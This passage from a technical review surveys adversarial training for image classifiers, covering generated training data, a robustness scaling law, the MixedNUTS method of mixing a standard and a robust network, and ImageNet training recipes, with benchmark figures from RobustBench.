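The average reflects roughly the last 200 updates, and researchers test the averaged network. Robust accuracy jumps up and down from epoch to epoch in adversarial training, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show for several recent methods in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*. Averaging smooths out the jumps, and in Pan and Yao's benchmark it added about six points to the robust accuracy of PGD training.

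Weight averaging can't undo overfitting that all the averaged weights share, and *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that averaging helps more when robust overfitting is small. Stronger augmentation had done little for adversarial training before, but combined with averaging it raised the best robust accuracy without outside data from 57.20% to 60.07%. At the end of each epoch, Liu and colleagues move the weights part of the way back to where they were an epoch earlier and continue training from there, with a stronger pull late in training.

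### How many examples robustness takes

Overfitting suggests a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a CIFAR-10 run in which the network classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. Its clean test accuracy was 87%, so the failure to generalise was mostly in robustness.

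They then proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 and the input has d features:

x = y·θ + σ·g

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers, each of size about 1, g is random noise from a normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The learner isn't given θ. It averages yᵢ·xᵢ over n labelled examples to get weights w, and predicts the sign of w·x.

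If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy against changes of up to ε, when ε is not very small, the number of examples needed lies between two limits:

c · ε²·√d / log d ≤ n ≤ C · ε²·√d

where c and C are constants. Multiplying the number of features by 100 therefore multiplies the examples needed by about 10, while one example remains enough for clean accuracy.

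For example, let d = 10,000, let every entry of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. The score y·(w·x) averages 10,000. With one training example its standard deviation is about 2,600, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But the weights are mostly noise and have an average absolute size of 4.1, so the worst change lowers the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000 ≈ 10,200, and the attack succeeds about half of the time. With four examples the noise in the weights is half as large and their average absolute size is 2.2. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and robust accuracy is above 99.9%.

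The upper limit comes from this averaging method. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm, including ones with unlimited computing time. After a few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ has only small entries. If none is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from a new input, and the learner can infer nothing about the class from what remains. Unlike in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, an accurate and robust classifier exists here, and a learner can find it with enough data.

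The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the kind of images. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, so rounding each value removes any change smaller than 1. One example is then again enough for robustness. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits that Schmidt and colleagues needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

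### Photographs with assigned labels

Labelling photographs takes a lot of work, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the additional examples need no labels in the Gaussian model. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples labels the rest. Even if a third of these labels are wrong, the correct ones outnumber them, so the average still points in the right direction, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows.

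They applied the idea to CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Start from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which other researchers had picked and labelled CIFAR-10 by hand. Most of its pictures belong to none of the ten classes, so train a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and use its scores to select 50,000 new images per class.
2. Remove any image that closely resembles a CIFAR-10 test image.
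3. Label the 500,000 new images with a standard network and train a second one on all 550,000 with the TRADES loss. This is the robust self-training that Raghunathan and colleagues also tested.

The resulting network, in row 36 of the RobustBench table, has 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. The original TRADES network, which was slightly deeper, scored 4.8 and 6.5 points lower. Standard training on the same 550,000 images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so extra data doesn't remove the need for adversarial training.

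Labels for the extra images made little difference in a test on photographs of house numbers, where all the extra images come with labels. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the 73,000 core training images. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues got about half of the gain from the first 100,000 additional images, and still saw a gain when only half of the added images belonged to the ten classes.

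### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the photographs with images from a generative model. They trained the generative model and a standard classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone. The classifier, which is right on 95.68% of test images, labelled the generated pictures. A third network then trained adversarially on both kinds, with a mixing factor α between 0 and 1:

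loss = α · (worst-case loss on real images) + (1 − α) · (worst-case loss on generated images)

It is surprising that the generated images help, because the generative model was trained only on the original training set. Gowal and colleagues argue that crops and flips stay too close to the original photographs, while generated images fill in the space between them. To test how realistic the images have to be, they drew a million from a normal distribution fitted to each class. These images are extremely blurry, but they raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when they made up a fifth of each batch and the rest was real. Better generators helped much more. The table shows the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million images from each generator. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower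 is better.

| Source of added images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

DDPM is an early diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and creates new ones by starting from pure noise. Its images helped more than StyleGAN2's despite a slightly worse FID, so FID is only a rough guide to how much generated images help. One difference is that StyleGAN2 produced close copies of its own images slightly more often.

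The best mixture of real and generated images depends on the generator. With the blurry images, training did worse than with real images alone when fewer than half the images were real. With DDPM images, training on generated images alone did better than training on real images alone. The labels can be fairly inaccurate. Robust accuracy still reached 58.15% when the classifier that assigned them was only 74.47% accurate.

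Gowal and colleagues also varied the number of images and the size of the network, which shows how the two work together:

| Network | No added images | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | – | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

Adding a hundred million generated images gained about 8 points for the smallest network and 9 for the larger ones, and most of that gain came from the first million images. Going from the smallest network to the largest added 6.5 points without generated images and 7.6 with them, so the gains from data and network size are nearly independent.

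Clean accuracy rose more slowly, reaching 88.74% for the largest network, compared with 85.29% for the same architecture without added images. An earlier paper from the same group, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), tested CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels. With a million DDPM images, CutMix raised this architecture's clean accuracy from 86.94% to 88.54% and its robust accuracy from 63.58% to 64.20%. Real photographs still gave better clean accuracy at this stage. The network in row 11, which was trained with them, has 92.23% clean accuracy and almost the same robust accuracy as the network trained on 100 million generated images.

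### Better diffusion models

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model that makes more realistic images in about 20 steps. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million EDM images reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was higher than that of every earlier network, including those trained on additional photographs.

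Two smaller networks on RobustBench, both WideResNet-28-10s, suggest that the quality of generated images matters more than their number. The one trained with 100 million DDPM images has 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy, and the one trained with 20 million EDM images has 92.44% and 67.31%. Their training recipes also differ in other ways, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

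Methods that use only the 50,000 real images have progressed far less. The best such entries on RobustBench have 58.09% and 58.04% robust accuracy. The first uses the same architecture as Rice and colleagues' network, a WideResNet-34-20, and its robust accuracy is 4.7 points higher and its clean accuracy 0.8 points higher. Augmentation with weight averaging reached 60.07%, which would rank above both entries, but that result is not in the table.

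### A scaling law

Row 1 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know how far more images, better images and larger networks could go, so they trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. Seven versions of the generators gave FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. The networks saw almost every image only once, so the results show the value of a new image rather than a repeated one. To these runs they fitted a formula for the test loss:

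loss = A / Nᵖ + B · (1 + FID)ʳ / D^q + E · (1 + FID)ˢ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third sets a minimum loss that better images can lower but a larger network or more images cannot. The loss is the TRADES loss with β = 5, measured on test images after 40 steps of PGD, so it covers both clean and robust performance. The formula also predicted the loss for two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

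Training needs about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations. One update takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, mainly because of the ten attack steps. For a given amount of computation, the formula gives the best split between parameters and images. With high-quality images, both should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, the network should be about three times as large and train on about three times as many images. With the lowest-quality images, a larger share of the computation should go into the network.

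By this measure, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more than three times as many images. It reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' network, at nearly the same clean accuracy. A network trained without any real photographs reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

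Their best network is a WideResNet-94-16. Its training covered 500 million images, with one real image for every seven generated ones, and took more than 10²¹ operations. The generated images came from three sets of 100 million. The network reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy (row 1).

The formula predicts little gain from further scaling. Even with perfect images (an FID of 0), robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many as the best network used, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time.

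The plateau is much less certain than the advice on budgets, which the new networks confirmed. The formula includes a floor by design, so the fit was almost certain to produce a plateau. The plateau's height depends on extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude and to better images than any generator made. Two versions of the formula gave floors at losses of 0.48 and 0.52. The constants also describe only one family of networks and one training method, and a better architecture could have a lower floor.

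### Altered images that people misread

A plateau below 100% might also mean that some altered images no longer match their labels. The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images and then the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the altered versions.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they also labelled correctly the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the altered images correctly.

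Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. Most of these showed nothing recognisable, but 39% were deceptive, meaning that most of the people and the network gave the same wrong answer. In one example, people no longer saw the horse in the original photograph. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%.

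The estimate for people could be too high or too low. AutoAttack changes images to fool the network, and changes meant to fool people might have fooled them more often. But the labellers also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so some of their mistakes come from poor photographs rather than the attack. Three labellers from one team are also a very small sample.

Still, the study found that changes within the 8/255 limit were enough to fool people on some images, whereas the changes that reliably fooled people in the work Tramèr and colleagues cited were about three times as large. The smaller changes were probably enough because attacks on a robust network have to change what the picture shows in order to succeed. A network can score well on those images only by keeping a label that people would reject, so meaningful robust accuracy has a limit below 100%. This need not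 limit clean accuracy, since the unaltered photographs keep their labels.

### Vision transformers

Architecture turned out to matter as well. A vision transformer splits a picture into small patches and computes how each patch relates to every other. Transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks, and earlier attempts to train them robustly on CIFAR-10 had fallen behind WideResNets. Wu and colleagues trained two sizes, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, on Wang and colleagues' 50 million EDM images. One epoch here means 50,000 images:

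| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last network trained on about 500 million images, as many as the network in row 1, but only 50 million of its generated images were distinct. Its clean accuracy is still 2.1 points higher and its robust accuracy 1.3 points higher. This suggests that the constants in the scaling law, which come from WideResNets, underestimate the accuracy other networks can reach. RobustBench did not list this network in April 2026.

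Transformers need a different training recipe from WideResNets. The ViT-B/2 reached 75.06% clean accuracy with the usual optimiser and 94.35% with a newer one called Lion, which made almost no difference to a WideResNet. The best share of generated images was also higher for transformers, at 90% rather than 80%. In a shorter test under 40 steps of PGD, a ViT-B/2 had 56.85% robust accuracy with real images alone, 73.77% with 90% generated images and 73.56% with generated images alone.

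Wu and colleagues kept the final weights instead of stopping early. Their networks' robust accuracy still rose between 2,000 and 10,000 epochs, whereas that of Rice and colleagues' networks began to fall soon after epoch 100. With this many images, training no longer has to stop early to avoid robust overfitting.

The clean accuracy of 95.76% is higher than the 94.78% of the standard model in the last row of the RobustBench table. This doesn't mean that the trade-off is gone, because the standard model is a much smaller network trained on 50,000 photographs. With Carmon and colleagues' extra photographs, a standard network of the same design reached 96.4%. The fair comparison is with the same transformer given standard training on the same images.

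Generative models may be useful for more than producing training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the internal features of diffusion models are partly robust, and that training a classifier to align its own features with them improved adversarial training across datasets and settings.

### CIFAR-100

The same methods leave a much larger gap between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The top entry in the RobustBench table is Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, again trained with 50 million generated images. It has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, a gap of 32.6 points, compared with 22.6 points for the same architecture on CIFAR-10.

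Clean and robust accuracy have both risen on this dataset too. With a million DDPM images added, the same architecture's robust accuracy rose from 30.03% to 33.49%, while its clean accuracy fell slightly, from 60.86% to 60.46%. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, 7.2 and 1.4 points above the top entry, so clean accuracy has recently improved more than robust accuracy.

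Several differences between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 could explain the gap. On CIFAR-100, the generative model has only 500 real photographs per class to learn from, instead of 5,000. CIFAR-100 also has more classes, many of them similar, so an attack has more wrong classes close to each image to push it towards. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling law only to CIFAR-10, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the gap more images could close.

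## MixedNUTS: combining a standard and a robust network

On CIFAR-100, the top entry on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of clean images correctly, while a good standard network reaches more than 90%. MixedNUTS, the third entry, closes about half of this gap without training a new network. It combines the outputs of an existing standard network and an existing robust one. Its clean accuracy is 83.08%, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, compared with 42.66% for the top entry.

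### Adaptive smoothing

The idea comes from *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023), which combines two networks with a fixed weight. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, developed it further. Let pₖ(x) be the probability that the standard network gives class k, and qₖ(x) the probability from the robust network. The mix gives class k the score

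ln( (1 − α) · pₖ(x) + α · qₖ(x) )

The weight α lies between 1/2 and 1. The logarithm turns the mixed probabilities back into scores because attack programs take scores as input. It doesn't change which class ranks first. If the mixture returned probabilities, an attack would apply softmax a second time, which can mask gradients.

The mix averages probabilities rather than raw scores because a probability never exceeds 1. Under attack, the standard network can therefore add at most 1 − α to a wrong class, whereas raw scores have no such limit.

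The method relies on a property of robust networks, which tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with two ResNet-18 networks, using the margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest probabilities. These are the averages:

| Images | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, classified correctly | 0.982 | 0.854 |
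| Clean, misclassified | 0.698 | 0.434 |
| Under AutoAttack, classified correctly | none | 0.774 |
| Under AutoAttack, misclassified | 0.986 | 0.553 |

The robust network's margin is larger on attacked images that it gets right (0.774) than on clean images that it gets wrong (0.434). A single weight can therefore let the robust network prevail on most of the former and the standard network on many of the latter. Here is a made-up example with α = 0.6 and two pictures of ships:

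| Picture | Output | Ship | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Standard network | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Attacked | Robust network | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Attacked | Mix | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Clean | Standard network | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Clean | Robust network | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Clean | Mix | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The mix answers "ship" both times, although each network is wrong once.

### What the certificate covers

If the robust network's margin is at least (1 − α)/α, the mix gives the same answer as the robust network, whatever the standard network outputs. At worst, the standard network gives probability 1 to another class and 0 to the class the robust network picks, which puts that class behind by 1 − α in the mix. The robust network's margin, multiplied by α, makes up at least that much. In the example the threshold is 0.67, so the guarantee covers the attacked picture, where the robust network's margin is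 0.75, but not the clean one, where it is 0.10. With α below 1/2, the threshold would be above 1, which no margin can reach.

This gives a certificate only if someone has proved that the robust network keeps its margin under every permitted change. Adversarial training provides no such proof, so for the networks on RobustBench the margin is an estimate from attacks. To get certificates, Bai and colleagues used randomised smoothing for the robust network. With the more general of their two bounds, the mix had certificates for more images at large distances than a single smoothed network with the same clean accuracy, but for fewer at small distances. No certificate covers an image that the robust network gets wrong, so the clean images that the mix gets right only because of the standard network have no guarantee.

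### A separate weight for each image

Adaptive smoothing lets α vary from image to image. Bai and colleagues proved that some function α(x) makes the mix right whenever either network is right, provided the permitted ranges around differently labelled images do not overlap. But the function in the proof depends on the true label, which is unknown for a new image.

In practice a third network, a modified ResNet-18, computes α from the internal features of the other two. Its design comes from a detector of adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had evaded, and training on stronger attacks was meant to fix this. On CIFAR-100, a mixing network trained on PGD images made without using its gradient had 40.04% accuracy under that attack and 23.54% under AutoAttack. Training on Auto-PGD images raised the AutoAttack figure to 32.94%. When Bai and colleagues added a loss to AutoAttack that pushes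 α down, towards the standard network, accuracy dropped only to 32.80%. The robust network alone had 36.98%.

For their RobustBench entries, they also restricted α to a narrow range, such as 0.96 to 1 on CIFAR-10. This limits the damage if an attack misleads the mixing network.

### The transformation in MixedNUTS

In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) removed the mixing network and went back to a fixed α. They replaced the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest, because that network is most confident when an attack has fooled it. When the two networks disagree, the mix outputs the robust network's class if the robust network's probability for that class exceeds its probability for the standard network's class by more than (1 − α)/α. Otherwise, the mix outputs the standard network's class.

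The switch works better if the robust network's margins are very large when it is right and very small when it is wrong. MixedNUTS pushes them apart by transforming the scores:

1. Rescale the robust network's scores for the image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add a constant c, which is negative, and apply GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that brings negative values close to zero.
3. Raise the size of each result to the power p and keep its sign.
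4. Multiply by a constant s, then apply softmax.

On CIFAR-100 the constants are c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and s = 0.612. If the two highest rescaled scores for an image are 5 and 3, they become about 25.9 and 0.2, and the other 98 become close to 0, so the margin is almost exactly 1. If a second image's highest scores are 3 and 2.5, they become 0.16 and 0.003, so the classes are almost equally likely and the margin is about 0.002. With α = 0.986 the threshold is 0.014, so the robust network determines the prediction for the first image, but the standard network can change it for the second.

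Bai and colleagues choose the constants using 1,000 images. They collect the robust network's scores on the clean images it gets wrong and on the attacked images it still gets right. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, they set the threshold so that 98.5% of these attacked images score above it. They keep the combination with the fewest misclassified clean images above the threshold, and calculate α from that threshold. On CIFAR-100, the attack takes about an hour on one GPU and the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

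The 1,000 images come from the test set, but CIFAR-100 accuracy was no lower on the other 9,000. On CIFAR-10, all three chosen constants lie at the edge of the range searched, so a wider search might find better ones. On the 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, mixing the networks without the transformation gave 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, compared with 82.8% and 41.6% for MixedNUTS.

The search uses attacks on the untransformed network as a shortcut. On CIFAR-100, this gave an estimate that half of the robust network's clean mistakes would remain above the threshold, but two thirds did with attacks on the transformed network. The constants it finds are therefore probably not the best possible.

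### The scores

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard ResNet-152 | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust half of MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust half of adaptive smoothing | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard ResNet-152 | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust half of both mixes | 75.22% | 42.66% |
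| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |

The CIFAR-100 rows give the more direct comparison, because MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing combine the same two networks there. MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy, while adaptive smoothing gains 10.0 and loses 3.9. On CIFAR-10 the gains are about 2 points, because the robust networks there were already much closer to the standard one in clean accuracy.

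### Attacks on the mixes

The standard network's all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient, so an ordinary attack would make MixedNUTS look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues therefore computed gradients from a substitute mix that uses the standard network's ordinary probabilities and bypasses most of the transformation. One attack used the substitute for both the loss and the gradient, then tested the resulting images on the real mix. The other used the substitute only for the gradient and took the loss from the real mix. The first was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.71%, compared with 70.08% for the second.

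Bypassing the transformation lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy under attack from 42.97% to 41.80%. Without the bypass, Square Attack also found 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed, which is a sign of gradient masking. With the bypass, it found none.

Another reason to trust these figures is that neither mix is reported to have higher robust accuracy than its robust network, unlike the Stable Neural ODE and MeanSparse entries. To fool MixedNUTS on an image that the robust network gets right, an attacker has to shrink that network's margin below the threshold and mislead the standard network with the same change. The main risk is that a better attack would find smaller margins.

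In April 2026, RobustBench listed no outside attack that had lowered either mix's figure. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attack that would suit testing them. It maximises the highest probability given to a wrong class minus the probability of the correct class, which is the negative of the margin that the switch depends on. The attack beat other single attacks in the paper's tests on top RobustBench entries. Adaptive smoothing came first in OODRobustBench's test with changed photographs and attacks, although that test did not target the mixing network.

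### Does mixing escape the trade-off?

Splitting robust error into natural and boundary error shows what mixing does on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 24.78% | 32.56% | 57.34% |
| MixedNUTS | 16.92% | 41.28% | 58.20% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 14.79% | 46.49% | 61.28% |

Mixing lowers natural error but raises boundary error by slightly more. The mix correctly classifies some clean images that the robust network gets wrong, but only by following the standard network, which an attacker can fool. If some images are attacked at full strength and the rest are clean, MixedNUTS is more accurate than its robust network alone as long as fewer than about 90% of images are attacked on CIFAR-100, or about 59% on CIFAR-10.

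Unlike TRADES, a mix also lets its owner change the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining, by choosing a share other than 98.5% and repeating the short search. Bai and colleagues mixed a standard network with a TRADES network and, at the same clean accuracy, got higher robust accuracy than TRADES networks trained with small values of β. But better training can also improve the balance. Instance adaptive adversarial training, which sets a different attack limit for each training image, matched a similar fixed-weight mix at 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under PGD.

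Some of the clean accuracy comes from extra data, because the ResNet-152 was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs that the robust networks were not trained on. Wu and colleagues' large transformer, a single network, has since achieved higher clean and robust accuracy than both mixes on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 0.6 points lower than that of MixedNUTS and its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher. Such a transformer could serve as the robust half of a mix.

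MixedNUTS has 499.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10, compared with 267.2 million for its robust network alone. Classifying an image takes 25% more computation than the robust network alone on CIFAR-10 and 39% more on CIFAR-100, where the robust network needs less computation. Adaptive smoothing takes 51% more on CIFAR-100 because of its mixing network.

Bai and colleagues report CIFAR results only at 8/255, the limit they also used to choose the constants. On CIFAR-100, the mix is 7.9 points more accurate than the robust network alone at ε = 0 and 0.9 points less accurate at 8/255, so the robust network must overtake it somewhere in between. This probably happens well below 8/255, because tiny changes are enough to fool a standard network. An attacker with a larger limit could push more of the robust network's margins below the threshold, and the constants would have to be chosen again.

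### Later ways to combine networks

Widening the robust network's margins during training should improve the combined model. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) does this for networks made of several subnetworks, or experts, with a router that chooses among them for each image. It combines a standard and a robust network of this kind, again with α between 0.5 and 1, then trains them together to widen the robust network's margins. Unlike MixedNUTS, this method requires additional training.

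Merging weights avoids running two networks. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) keeps all the trained weights fixed and learns only the coefficients for combining them, using a loss with the same two terms as TRADES. The merged network takes hardly any longer to run than a single network. But as Bai and colleagues point out, merging usually requires networks with the same architecture and starting weights. MixedNUTS can combine any two classifiers.

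Wang combined a network's usual final layer with a second one, on the same network, that measures distances to class averages. In the first version, the usual layer's predicted labels determined the averages. This version seemed robust only because the choice of label was all-or-nothing, the same kind of step that Bai and colleagues had to bypass in their attacks. Wang then trained a small extra network to mix these averages with more stable ones.

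## ImageNet: adversarial training on a harder task

An ImageNet network usually receives a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. It has to choose among 1,000 classes. The best ImageNet entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 59.68%, although the attacker may change each value by only 4/255, half the CIFAR limit. At 8/255, the most robust network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) scored 33.2%, compared with 73.71% for the top CIFAR-10 entry.

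### The limit and the cost of training

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, a worst-case change to an image affects the output more than a random change of the same size, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The factor is about 388 for an ImageNet picture and 55 for a CIFAR image, which is one reason to expect the same ε to be harder to resist on larger pictures. Singh and colleagues note that changes above 4/255 might still be imperceptible, so visibility alone doesn't explain the smaller limit used for ImageNet.

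Training also takes far more computation on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. Attacking each image with two gradient steps and then updating the weights takes three forward-backward passes, so 300 epochs take about 1.15 billion passes. Researchers therefore use one to three attack steps on ImageNet instead of the seven or ten common on CIFAR-10.

Training with the weaker attack reduces robustness only slightly. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network, for 50 epochs, it reached 46.4% robust accuracy with one attack step and 47.5% with two. In a 300-epoch run, a third step added 0.7 points. The one-step network remained robust under AutoAttack, so it did not have the catastrophic overfitting that one-step training can cause on CIFAR-10.

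### A recipe in four steps

Singh and colleagues began with 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with random cropping as the only augmentation. They then made four changes, one after another:

1. They replaced the input layer. A ConvNeXt normally cuts the picture into separate 4-by-4-pixel patches and turns each into a list of features in one step. A vision transformer (ViT) does the same with 16-by-16 patches. The replacement, called ConvStem, is a short stack of convolutional layers, each of which halves the width and height. A ConvNeXt-T needs two such layers and a ViT needs four.
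2. They started from a network that had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way, instead of from random weights.
3. They added heavy augmentation, which distorts, blends and partly erases the training pictures.
4. They extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs.

The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255 after each change, for a ConvNeXt-T and a ViT-S of similar size:

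| Training | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64.0% | 37.1% | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| + ConvStem | 64.2% | 37.6% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
| + standard pre-training | 69.1% | 42.2% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs | 72.7% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

For the ConvNeXt, clean accuracy rose by 8.7 points and robust accuracy by 12.4. For the ViT, they rose by 11.0 and 16.3 points. The recipe achieved these gains without images from outside ImageNet, so a poor training recipe can account for a good part of the clean accuracy that a robust network lacks. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset brought no further benefit.

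How much each change helps depends on the changes made before it. Earlier researchers had advised against heavy augmentation in adversarial training because networks collapsed or failed to learn, and Singh and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained a ConvNeXt this way from random weights. When they started from pre-trained weights, heavy augmentation worked from the first epoch. It did not improve the ViT's robust accuracy until they trained the network for longer.

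ConvStem has a large effect on accuracy under attacks that the networks never trained against, although its effect in the table is small. Singh and colleagues tested an ℓ2 limit of 2 and an ℓ1 limit of 75, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With the full recipe, ConvStem raised the ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% under the ℓ2 attack and from 14.9% to 24.5% under the ℓ1 attack. The ViT-S gained 12.9 and 11.6 points, respectively. Removing the convolutional input layer from InternImage, another recent network, lowered its ℓ1 and ℓ2 robustness but left its ℓ∞ robustness unchanged. Singh and colleagues don't know why the input layer matters so much for these attacks.

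The recipe also works for larger networks. A ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, which has 89 million parameters, reached 75.90% clean and 56.14% robust accuracy after 250 epochs of training with two attack steps. Another group trained a ConvNeXt-B with the ordinary input layer for 300 epochs with three attack steps, and it reached 76.02% clean and 55.82% robust accuracy. This took 1,200 passes per image, compared with 750 for the ConvStem model.

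Singh and colleagues trained this ConvNeXt-B for another 25 epochs at the larger limit of 8/255. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 30.4% to 33.2%, and its clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.7%. Even before the extra training, it did better on both measures than the previous best, XCiT-L, which was trained at 8/255 from the start and scored 69.2% clean and 28.7% robust.

### Testing at a higher resolution

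A network trained on 224-pixel pictures can also classify larger versions of them. Standard networks often gain clean accuracy this way, but at a fixed ε a larger picture also helps the attacker. Singh and colleagues measured which effect is stronger by testing the ConvNeXt-B at several resolutions without retraining it:

| Limit ε | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
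| 0 (clean) | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, the gain from a sharper picture outweighs the attacker's advantage at all three larger sizes, but at 8/255 it does so only at 256 pixels. The linear model would predict a loss at every size, so it does not accurately predict the effect of adding pixels without new content.

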